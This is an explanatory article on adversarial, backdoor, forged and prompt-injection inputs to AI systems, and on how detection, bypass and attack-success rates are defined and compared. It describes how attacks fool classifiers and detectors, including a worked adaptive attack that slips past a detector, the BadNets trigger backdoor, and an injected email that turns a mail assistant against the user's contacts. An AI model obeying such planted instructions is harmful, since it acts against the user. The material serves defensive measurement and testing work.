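# Detecting adversarial and forged inputs to AI systems, and how the detection rate is defined

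## What deceptive inputs are and what a detector does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems classify photographs, scan programs for malware, check faces against identity documents and act on text from emails and web pages. A deceptive input is one that somebody made or altered on purpose so that an AI system treats it wrongly. A detector is a component meant to recognise such inputs. Developers often report its success as a detection rate, the share of all deceptive inputs that the detector flags.

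In 2004 researchers showed that deceptive inputs could get past the linear classifiers then common in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy and glossary of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define an evasion attack as one that changes the input to a finished model, and a poisoning attack as one that tampers with the training data or the model itself. For generative AI (systems that produce text or images), they add direct prompting attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the system will process. The taxonomy also covers the theft of private data from models, which often involves no deceptive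 input.

Researchers do not agree on what an adversarial example is. The NIST glossary defines it as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior", which requires both an alteration and a failure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker started from a genuine input. The term "deceptive input" follows that paper's emphasis on purpose. It is convenient to reserve "adversarial example" for the narrower case of a genuine input that somebody changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer.

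### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method and a kind of input. Most research on detection concerns six families, which differ in what is false about the input and who has the authority to judge it false.

The best-known example of a small pixel change is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon once the pixels are altered. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces both versions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture counts as deceptive because the classifier's label changed even though the picture still shows a panda, as anyone who looks at it can confirm. Benchmarks rarely include this human check. They keep the original photograph's label,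 on the assumption that a small enough change cannot make it wrong.

In a physical patch attack, the attacker controls an object rather than the image file. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Such a pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. Traffic rules determine the classifier's correct answer, since drivers must still stop at a stop sign that has stickers on it.

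Triggers depend on earlier tampering. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The same patched image would be harmless to a model trained on clean data, so nobody can tell from the image alone that it is deceptive. The attacker may be the only person who knows what the trigger looks like.

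A malware author who wants to evade an AI scanner has to change the program file without breaking the program. Researchers did this against the malware detection model of Cylance, a security company, with a universal method, meaning one that doesn't have to be reworked for each file. A "harmless" verdict is wrong if the program does harm when it runs. In this family of deceptive inputs, the deceived model is itself the detector, so any input that deceives it also escapes detection.

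Forged faces and voices are inputs whose claimed origin is false. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to verify people's identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic imitations of a real person) or held up images and videos of somebody else to try to claim unemployment benefits. The system may have correctly identified whose face it was, but these people also falsely claimed that the person was sitting in front of the camera, which only facts outside the picture can refute. A synthetic copy of a customer's voice, played to a bank over the telephone, would be a forged input for the same reason.

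Malicious instructions work because a language model receives instructions and the text it processes through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email that tells an AI model inside the recipient's mail program to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list. The email may be written in ordinary English, but it is deceptive because the model treats it as an instruction when the user never gave one, and the user is the person who can confirm this. With a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, the user did give the instruction, and the developer's or operator's rules determine whether the model should have followed it.

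### An adversarial example worked by hand

A classifier small enough to check on paper shows how a slight change can flip an answer. Suppose that an image has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and that a linear classifier must tell a 7 from a 3. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive total means "7" and a negative total means "3". Let the weights be (2, −3, 1, −2) and the constant 1.4. A genuine 7 has the brightnesses (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), which gives

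(2 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.7) + 1.4 = 0.5

and the correct answer, "7".

Now an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. To push the total down as far as possible, the attacker steps against the sign of each weight: down by 0.1 where the weight is positive, up by 0.1 where it is negative. The new image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), and

(2 × 0.5) − (3 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.8) + 1.4 = −0.3

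so the classifier answers "3". No pixel moved far, but all four moves pulled the total in the same direction, and it fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. There are sixteen ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, and only two of them bring the total below zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if each of n features moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. With the same limit on each pixel, the effect on the total therefore grows with the number of pixels. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, have 784 pixels each. If the average weight were still 2, moving every pixel by one 8-bit step (1/255) would shift the total by about 6, roughly twelve times the margin that protected the four-pixel 7.

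"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of the method on a linear classifier that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but the images are almost entirely ink and blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

For neural networks they replaced the weights with the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the model's error. This fast gradient sign method fooled one network on 89.4% of altered digits. They inferred that neural networks are vulnerable because such networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation. It reports that a genuine input and its altered version lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is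 less linear along the direction of attack than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers, but it is less clear why the method works on deep networks.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Since an input is either deceptive or genuine, and the detector either flags it or does not, there are four possible outcomes.

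| | Detector flags the input | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive input** | caught attack | missed attack |
| **Genuine input** | false alarm | accepted genuine input |

An identity check might score how suspicious each applicant looks and flag anyone who scores above 0.7. A fraudster in a mask scores 0.9 (caught), and a deepfake scores 0.5 (missed). An honest applicant in poor light scores 0.8 (a false alarm), and another honest applicant scores 0.1 (accepted). Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches the deepfake but still flags the honest applicant in poor light. Raising it to 0.85 accepts that applicant but still misses the deepfake. No threshold classifies all four people correctly, because the deepfake scores lower than one of the honest applicants. Fixing this would require a detector that scores both forgeries higher than both honest applicants.

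Some detectors are separate programs that screen inputs before the main model receives them. Others are part of the model, as an extra answer that means "reject". In both cases, detecting a deceptive input is separate from handling it correctly. When the detector flags an input, the system may block it, pass it to a person, as one commercial detector of phishing pages does when it is unsure, or log the flag without anyone reviewing it. When the detector misses an attack, the attack does no damage if the main model still answers correctly.

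### Threat models

A detector that works against one attacker may be useless against another, so a claim about detection needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

Researchers specify the attacker's knowledge most often. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. The four-pixel attack was white-box because it used the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside but can usually submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Keeping the model secret gives only modest protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against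 the real target.

An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular detector in use. The NIST taxonomy places it under white-box attacks, but an attacker can know everything about a classifier without knowing that a detector checks its inputs. Suppose the owner of the four-pixel classifier adds a detector that flags any image whose total is within 0.4 of zero, expecting that attacked images tend to have totals just past zero. It flags the altered 7, whose total is −0.3, and accepts the genuine one, whose total is 0.5. An attacker who learns the rule takes steps of 0.125 instead of 0.1. The total is now −0.5, so the classifier still outputs "3" but the detector doesn't flag the image.

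Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a question of whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must choose a method without reference to the defender's model, their inputs form a fixed population that the defender can sample and learn to recognise. If attackers move second and tailor their method to the model, there is no fixed population to learn. Many early detection papers did not specify which case they assumed, and Gilmer and colleagues think more clarity might have prevented a cycle in which defences were published and then broken. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of ten detection methods, found that many defences failed even against an attacker who was unaware of them.

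What the attacker may change gets less attention, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that it deserves more. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

- a change to a given input that no human could notice
- any change that preserves the content of a given input
- any input at all that would not arouse a person's suspicion
- any input that carries a required payload, such as malware that still has to work
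- an input with no constraints

Much of the research on pixel changes assumes that attackers must make their changes nearly invisible, but real attackers often don't need to. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automated copyright checks. Their viewers can see the alteration and do not mind. A detector of faint pixel noise is not designed to find changes like these.

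The last part of the threat model is the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs the system to give one particular wrong answer, for instance when an impostor has to pass as a specific account holder. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer is enough.

### Detection, robustness and unusual inputs

A robust classifier answers correctly despite the attack, so it would still answer "7" to the altered image, whereas a detector may refuse to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the two so that they can be compared. A classifier is robust on an input if it answers correctly for every version of that input within a given distance. A classifier with a reject option is robust on the input if it answers the unaltered version correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either answers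 correctly or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered version counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would score perfectly.

Tramèr proved that refusing altered inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it looks. The apparent difference is one reason many researchers turned to detection. A detector that is robust up to distance d can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to distance d/2, with no additional training data. The new classifier receives an input that somebody has moved by at most d/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier gives the detector's answer. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within d/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that one. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within d/2 and the detector accepts it.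 Any input the search finds is at most d/2 + d/2 = d from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an input under a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

Such a search would take far too long on a real neural network, and the proof does not produce a usable defence. It can, however, be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. None of the papers had claimed to have such a classifier. The argument depends on a genuine original and a fixed distance from it, so it is of little use for a wholly synthetic face or an email with planted instructions.

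People also confuse detecting attacks with spotting unusual inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) puts five versions of this second task in one framework: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or different conditions than the training data, such as a photograph taken in snow when the model learned only from summer pictures. Most unusual inputs don't come from an attacker. Some attacks do look unusual in this sense, and a detector of unusual inputs will catch those. But Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial examples may also come from the same distribution as the training data. The brightnesses (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), for instance, are not unusual in themselves.

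Detecting an AI system's lies means judging whether its own statements are honest, rather than whether its inputs are deceptive. The evidence comes from its outputs or its internal workings. Both problems can arise in a single incident, as when a web page with hidden instructions causes a chatbot to give its user a false summary. A detector of deceptive inputs would examine the web page, while a lie detector would examine the summary and might find nothing wrong if the chatbot was faithfully repeating what had been planted in the page.

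### Hard cases

Suppose someone alters an image to fool a classifier, but the classifier still answers correctly. The image is a deceptive input by the test of purpose, but it is not an adversarial example by the wording of the NIST glossary, because it caused no error. The choice of definition affects measurement, because a tester who discards failed attacks before counting will run the detector on a different set of inputs than one who keeps them, and that set may be harder or easier. Under either definition, it doesn't matter whether a human would be fooled, as the cropped boxing match shows.

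A genuine but unusual photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach, may well confuse a classifier. If nobody intended this, the result is an ordinary mistake, and a detector that flags the photograph has raised a false alarm. But an attacker might submit the same photograph because they have noticed that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues emphasize who supplied the input, which suggests calling this an attack even though the image is unaltered. A detector that works from the image alone could not separate the two cases. It would need information about the sender or how the image arrived.

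An AI-made portrait on the cover of a novel does not deceive any system, even if it is flawless. The same file becomes a deceptive input when somebody uploads it to an identity check as a photograph of themselves. A tool that recognises synthetic images would correctly flag it as AI-made in both places. Judged as a detector of deceptive inputs, however, the tool would have caught one attack and raised one false alarm. If a website's policy were to label every AI-made picture, both flags would be correct, because the policy would depend on how the picture was made and not on what somebody was trying to do with it.

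## What the detection rate counts

Two testers can agree about which inputs are deceptive and still report very different detection rates for the same detector, because they divide by different totals. The usual detection rate is the share of all deceptive inputs in the test that the system detects. Another possible definition divides the number of deceptive inputs the system handles correctly by the number it detects. This second ratio can be close to 100% even if the system misses most attacks.

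An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. An online marketplace uses an image classifier to find banned goods in sellers' photographs. A separate detector looks for attacks, which are photographs altered to fool the classifier. A test contains 1,000 attacks and 9,000 genuine photographs. The detector flags 180 attacks and 20 genuine photographs. The marketplace handles 171 of the flagged attacks correctly and mishandles the other nine, for instance because its software logs the flag but still publishes the listing. Of the 820 attacks that the detector misses, 500 do no harm because the classifier still recognises the banned goods. The other 320 put banned goods on sale.

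| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 180 (171 handled correctly, 9 mishandled) | 820 (500 harmless, 320 harmful) | 1,000 |
| **Genuine photographs** | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

All the measures below come from these counts. An attack counts as successful if it puts banned goods on sale.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
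| Detection rate | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% |
| Precision | flagged attacks ÷ all flagged inputs | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged genuine inputs ÷ all genuine inputs | 20 ÷ 9,000 = 0.2% |
| Handled-to-detected ratio | flagged attacks handled correctly ÷ flagged attacks | 171 ÷ 180 = 95% |
| Correct outcomes on attacks | attacks handled correctly, flagged or not ÷ all attacks | 671 ÷ 1,000 = 67.1% |
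| Attack success rate | attacks that achieve their aim ÷ all attempts | 329 ÷ 1,000 = 32.9% |
| Bypass rate | attacks that fool the classifier and escape the detector ÷ all attacks | 320 ÷ 1,000 = 32% |

The attack success rate differs from the bypass rate only because the nine mishandled attacks succeeded even though the detector caught them.

Testers often write such formulas with four abbreviations: TP for true positives (the 180 flagged attacks), FP for false positives (the 20 false alarms), FN for false negatives (the 820 missed attacks) and TN for true negatives (the 8,980 accepted genuine photographs). *Quality elements and testing methods of machine learning model and system* (2019), a standard from the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), defines precision as TP ÷ (TP + FP) and recall, another name for the detection rate, as TP ÷ (TP + FN). It lists both under retrieval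 tasks. For classification tasks it gives accuracy, the share of all inputs that the system gets right. The marketplace's detector is right about 180 attacks and 8,980 genuine photographs, so its accuracy is 91.6%, compared with 90% for a detector that never flags anything.

### What "detected" and "handled" include

The handled-to-detected ratio depends on which attacks count as "handled correctly". In the ordinary sense of the phrase, the 500 harmless misses count, because the classifier gave the right answer despite the alteration. Including them raises the numerator to 671 while the denominator stays at 180, so the ratio is 373%. To keep the ratio at or below 100%, the tester has to leave out every attack that the detector did not flag, as in the table.

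"Detected" could mean the 180 flagged attacks or all 200 flagged photographs. A tester who made the attacks already knows which alarms are false, but a marketplace in ordinary operation has to investigate all 200 to find out. Dividing the 171 correctly handled attacks by all 200 alarms gives 85.5%. This figure equals the handled-to-detected ratio multiplied by the precision (0.95 × 0.90), so even a perfect response cannot raise it above the precision. It also combines mishandled attacks, which the operator would reduce by changing the response, with false alarms, which the operator would reduce by changing the detector. If the tester also counts a false alarm as handled correctly once a reviewer releases the photograph, and reviewers release all 20 genuine photographs, the figure rises to 191 ÷ 200 = 95.5%.

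"Handled" is just as ambiguous. It may mean the system blocked the attack, passed it to a person or answered correctly despite it. Suppose the 171 handled attacks consist of 120 uploads that the software blocked, 40 that it sent to a reviewer and 11 that the classifier labelled correctly without help from the flag. Counting only the blocked uploads gives a ratio of 66.7%, and adding those sent to a reviewer gives 88.9%. The ratio reaches 95% only if it includes the last 11, which should not be credited to the detector.

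Reviewers can also wrongly approve photographs sent to them. If they wrongly approved 10 of the 40, a tester who counted every referral as correct handling would still report 95%, while one who waited for the reviewers' decisions would report 161 ÷ 180 = 89.4%.

Some systems automatically block everything they flag. If blocking counts as correct handling, their ratio is always 100%, even when the detector flags only one of 1,000 attacks. The ratio is informative only when a system can respond incorrectly to an alarm.

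### Raising the ratio by detecting less

Suppose the marketplace's engineers make the detector more cautious, so that it flags only the 50 attacks that are easiest to recognise and handle. The marketplace handles all 50 correctly. Its handled-to-detected ratio rises from 95% to 100%, while its detection rate falls from 18% to 5%.

The other 130 attacks that the detector used to flag now reach the classifier unflagged. If they do harm as often as the earlier misses did (320 times in 820), about 79 of them will be harmless, and the share of attacks with a correct outcome will fall from 67.1% to about 63%. That share would fall unless at least 121 of the 130 were harmless.

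This can happen without any intention to mislead. When engineers raise a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, they first stop detecting the attacks with the lowest suspicion scores, which may also be the hardest for reviewers to judge. A team that watched only the handled-to-detected ratio would think the system had improved. Multiplying the ratio by the detection rate corrects for this by giving the share of all attacks that the system both detects and handles correctly. In the example, that share falls from 17.1% to 5%.

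The ratio is useful for judging the response after an alarm. The marketplace can compare two review teams by giving both the same 180 flagged attacks. If one team handles 171 correctly and the other 153, comparing their ratios of 95% and 85% is fair because neither team influenced the denominator.

Better detection would improve outcomes more than a better response to alarms. A perfect response to the existing alarms would prevent only nine more attacks from ending badly, raising correct outcomes from 67.1% to 68%. Doubling the detection rate to 36%, with no improvement in the response, would raise them to about 73%, provided that the newly flagged attacks were typical of the 820 that the detector used to miss. The gain is smaller than the 171 additional correctly handled attacks would suggest, because about 110 of the 180 newly flagged attacks would have done no harm anyway.

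### Which attacks to divide by

Testers who use the ordinary detection rate still have to decide which attacks to count in its denominator. The simplest choice is to count every attempt, which gives the marketplace's 18%. This count includes clumsy attacks that would have failed without a detector, but it doesn't depend on how the system under test behaves, so testers can run the same 1,000 attacks against two systems.

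Success and detection rates per attempt can differ from the rates per attacker or per target. Suppose that the 1,000 photographs show 100 banned products, each altered in ten different ways. The attack success rate per attempt is 32.9%, but the share of products that go on sale at least once could be anything from 33%, if the successes are concentrated in as few products as possible, to 100%. It would be about 98% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Repetition can also help the defender. On the same assumption, the detector would flag at least one photograph for about 86% of the products, so a detection rate of 18% per attempt might be quite useful to a marketplace that investigates a seller after a single flag.

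An attack success rate should be reported with how hard the attacker tried. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing AI models, recommends judging attacks by how their effect on a model's performance varies with effort, such as the size of the changes or the number of queries. A success rate of 32.9% after one attempt per product is much more serious than the same rate after a thousand.

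Tests of language models may also count refusals. The World Digital Technology Academy's standard *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) uses an attack success rate and a decline rate as its key measures. A model can refuse an attack that no detector flagged, so a decline rate is not a detection rate. It also needs a stated denominator, because declining 90% of attacks is good but declining 90% of ordinary requests would make the model useless.

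#### Only attacks that fool the model

A tester may instead divide by the number of attacks that would have fooled the classifier without a detector. This suits someone deciding whether to add a detector to an existing classifier, because it leaves out attacks that the classifier already resists. The tester also has to run the classifier on the flagged photographs to find out whether they would have fooled it.

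In the marketplace example, the detector flagged 18% of all attempts, but its detection rate for attacks that would fool the classifier could be higher or lower. Of the missed attacks, 320 fooled the classifier. If 140 of the 180 flagged attacks would also have fooled it, there were 460 such attacks and the detector flagged 30.4% of them. But the detector may be better at spotting crude alterations that don't work. If only 40 of the flagged attacks would have fooled the classifier, the total is 360 and the detector flagged 11.1%.

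The bypass rate has the same ambiguity. In the table it is 32%, or 320 of all 1,000 attacks. Over the 460 attacks that would have fooled the classifier, it is 320 ÷ 460 = 69.6%. The second figure is always 100% minus the detection rate on those attacks, whereas the first also depends on how many attacks the classifier classifies correctly without the detector.

Dividing by successful attacks makes systems harder to compare, because a different set of attacks fools each classifier. If a marketplace improved its classifier, the attacks that still fooled it might be subtle ones that its detector rarely flagged. The reported detection rate could then fall even though fewer banned goods went on sale.

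#### Only inputs first classified correctly

A classifier sometimes gets an input wrong before anyone alters it. Suppose this was true of 60 of the 1,000 original photographs, and that all 60 led to banned goods going on sale. These 60 are among the 329 successful attacks, but the alteration did not cause the mistake. Leaving them out gives an attack success rate of 269 ÷ 940 = 28.6%, compared with 32.9% for all attempts.

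*Metrics*, a documentation page from the software company Holistic AI, describes a closely related measure, adversarial accuracy, as a model's ability to classify altered inputs correctly, including whether it preserves its correct classifications. A tester who wants to know what an attack accomplished has good reason to count only inputs the model classified correctly before they were altered, but a marketplace that wants to know how often banned goods get through should keep the 60 in the count. This restriction cannot apply to an attack without a genuine original, such as a wholly synthetic face.

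#### Only attacks that every system detects

The handled-to-detected ratio is especially misleading in comparisons between whole systems, because each system's denominator is the number of attacks its own detector flags. Suppose a rival system flags 600 of the 1,000 attacks and handles 540 of those correctly. Its ratio is 90%, lower than the marketplace's 95%, even though it detects and correctly handles more than three times as many attacks.

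A tester can make the comparison fairer by using only the attacks that both systems detect. Suppose there are 150 of these, and the marketplace handles 143 correctly (95.3%) while the rival handles 147 (98%). The rival therefore responds better to these attacks. Its overall ratio was lower because it also detected 450 attacks that the marketplace missed, and it handled only 393 of those correctly.

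This common set can be used to compare responses but not detectors, because every system detects 100% of it by definition. It also probably contains the easier attacks. If the tester added a third system that flagged only 40 attacks, the common set would shrink to at most 40, and the weakest detector would largely determine which attacks the others were judged on.

### What the quality standards leave unmeasured

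ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard published in 2023, contains quality models for AI systems, which are structured lists of the properties that such systems should have. One of these properties is robustness, which means that a system keeps its level of correctness under any circumstances. Another is intervenability, the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent damage or danger. Gordieiev, Gordieieva and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that the standard has no metrics for any of these properties. A companion document from 2024, ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems and describes measures and indicators, but they found no concrete metrics in it either. The catalogue entry for its British edition, BSI's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), lists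 it as current but under review.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, the general standard for software quality, added a property called resistance, which is the capability of a product to keep operating while a malicious actor attacks it. ISO/IEC 25059 is based on the 2011 edition, so its model for AI systems does not include resistance. Gordieiev and colleagues add it to an updated model and propose measures for it, including an "Attack Resistance Rate". That name could describe several of the fractions above. In the marketplace example, it could equally refer to the 67.1% of all attacks that ended well or the 95% of flagged attacks that the marketplace handled correctly. Gordieiev and colleagues describe their metrics as a starting point for discussion and have not yet tried them on real AI systems.

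The handled-to-detected ratio resembles a common type of measure in software testing, which divides the cases that went well by all cases. One example is the intervention success rate, which Gordieiev and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Guo, Guo and Li. It is the percentage of users' intervention instructions that a system identifies correctly and carries out with the desired result. Instructions that the system fails to recognise stay in the denominator, so the same calculation for attacks would include undetected ones and give the marketplace 171 ÷ 1,000 = 17.1%. Guo, Guo and Li also measure how long the system takes to respond. For attacks, response time would distinguish a marketplace that removes a fraudulent listing in a minute from one that removes it after the goods have been sold.

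CESA's standard has a similar measure for misuse, the share of misuse test cases that a model resists, with every test case again in the denominator. For robustness, testers following the standard generate adversarial examples and noisy data, then check whether the system still runs normally and returns results in the agreed format, and how its performance changes. A fooled classifier can easily meet the format requirement, as the four-pixel classifier did when it called an altered 7 a "3".

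The standard gives only one formula for resistance to adversarial attack. It measures how much a model's fit, which may be its accuracy, changes after the tester adds noise and outliers to the data. The standard suggests adding random noise to 20% of the validation samples. This is a poor substitute for an attack because random changes mostly cancel out, so a model could score well and still be easy to fool.

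An appendix to the standard gives an example of such a test for a system that diagnoses epilepsy from recorded conversations. The example requires accuracy above 90% but sets no minimum percentage for resistance to attack. To test resistance, the tester creates adversarial examples and examines the output. The stated requirement is that training converges and the output is normal.

#### Local targets and common targets

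Under the ISO approach, an organisation can always choose a measure, set a target and rate its own product against it. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, calls this "local" benchmarking. He argues that comparing different products is much harder because even a single task such as image classification allows thousands of combinations of models, algorithms and training data. He also concludes that several well-known benchmarks comply with the ISO quality standards, at least one of them unintentionally. If so, we can infer little from compliance alone about which rate a developer reports or how high it is.

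Trenta gives a formula for combining many measures into one quality score. Each result is divided by a benchmark, such as the best value so far, and then weighted. Suppose that the marketplace gives equal weight to its handled-to-detected ratio and its detection rate, with 95% and 18% as the benchmarks. Its original system scores exactly 1. The cautious version that flags only the 50 easiest attacks scores

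½ × (100 ÷ 95) + ½ × (5 ÷ 18) = 0.67

and the loss of detection is obvious. If the marketplace used only the handled-to-detected ratio, the cautious version would score 1.05 and look like an improvement. Both ways of scoring would be open to an organisation that sets its own measures and weights.

A standard can set a common target if it specifies the test conditions. Trenta cites a benchmark for AI processors from the International Telecommunication Union, ITU-T F.748.11, that specifies a model, an image collection and a target accuracy of 74.9%. A comparable standard for detectors would have to specify the attacks, how much effort the attacker may use and which attempts count. This would make results easier to compare, but developers could tune their detectors to the specified attacks, and a real attacker could use others.

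### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. These include tampering with training data and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

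Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate, no maximum false-alarm rate and no limit on successful attacks. What is appropriate depends on the circumstances and the risks. The article does require providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it does not specify those metrics. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

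Article 15 distinguishes detecting an attack from responding to it. A provider whose system performed like the marketplace's could cite the 95% as evidence about its response, but its detection rate would be 18%. Article 15 does not specify whether that is enough.

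## Thresholds, false alarms and averages

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both detections and false alarms, so a published detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Even together, the two figures can mislead, because attacks may be far rarer in real traffic than in the test, and a detector with a good average detection rate may almost never flag one kind of attack.

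### The ROC curve

In the earlier identity check, the two fraudsters scored 0.9 and 0.5, and the two honest applicants scored 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose six more people apply. Three are fraudsters, who score 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3, and three are honest, who score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. As the operator lowers the threshold, the results change as follows.

| Threshold | Fraudsters flagged | Detection rate | Honest applicants flagged | False-alarm rate |
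|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, but it can raise one without raising the other. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.45 catches another fraudster without flagging any more honest applicants, while moving it from 0.45 to 0.35 only flags another honest applicant. The choice between 0.85, 0.45 and 0.25 depends on how much worse it is to pay a fraudster than to delay an honest claim.

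A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates for every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores would give a diagonal line on average. A perfect detector's curve would pass through the top left corner.

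The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random deceptive input gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. The ten applicants form 25 pairs of one fraudster and one honest person, and the fraudster has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, testers can use it to compare detectors whose developers chose different thresholds. For the same reason, an operator cannot use it to work out how many attacks a detector will catch at a threshold whose false alarms the operator can handle.

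### Equal AUROC and unequal detection

Two hypothetical detectors show that very different detectors can have the same AUROC. Detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any genuine input, and the other 20% no differently from genuine inputs. Detector B scores 80% of genuine inputs lower than any attack, and the other 20% no differently from attacks. Both have an AUROC of (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9.

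| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, A catches sixteen times as many attacks as B. All of B's false alarms come from the 20% of genuine inputs that resemble attacks. To keep false alarms to 1% of genuine inputs, B can flag only a twentieth of that group, and therefore only a twentieth of the attacks. B is the better choice for an operator who must catch every attack and can tolerate a 20% false-alarm rate.

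Real detectors can differ just as sharply. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) compares two generations of Meta's PromptGuard, which screens text for jailbreaks. On English prompts, the older version had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger of two newer versions had 0.98. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the older version caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one 97.5%. These figures come from Meta's private benchmark, so outsiders cannot check them, but *PromptShield* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Among the earlier detectors it tested, PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at low false-alarm rates, though still only 20.4% at a 1% rate.

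Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain why this happens. They studied a different detection problem, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, and more than half of it comes from false-alarm rates above 50%, where a positive result is of little use. For Detector B, that range contributes 0.5 of the 0.9. One simple attack in their study guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test, but did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%. They recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which enlarge the region of low false-alarm rates, and optionally adding the detection rate at a fixed low rate such as 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise evaluates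 how well detectors rank prompts separately from how well they decide which to allow or block.

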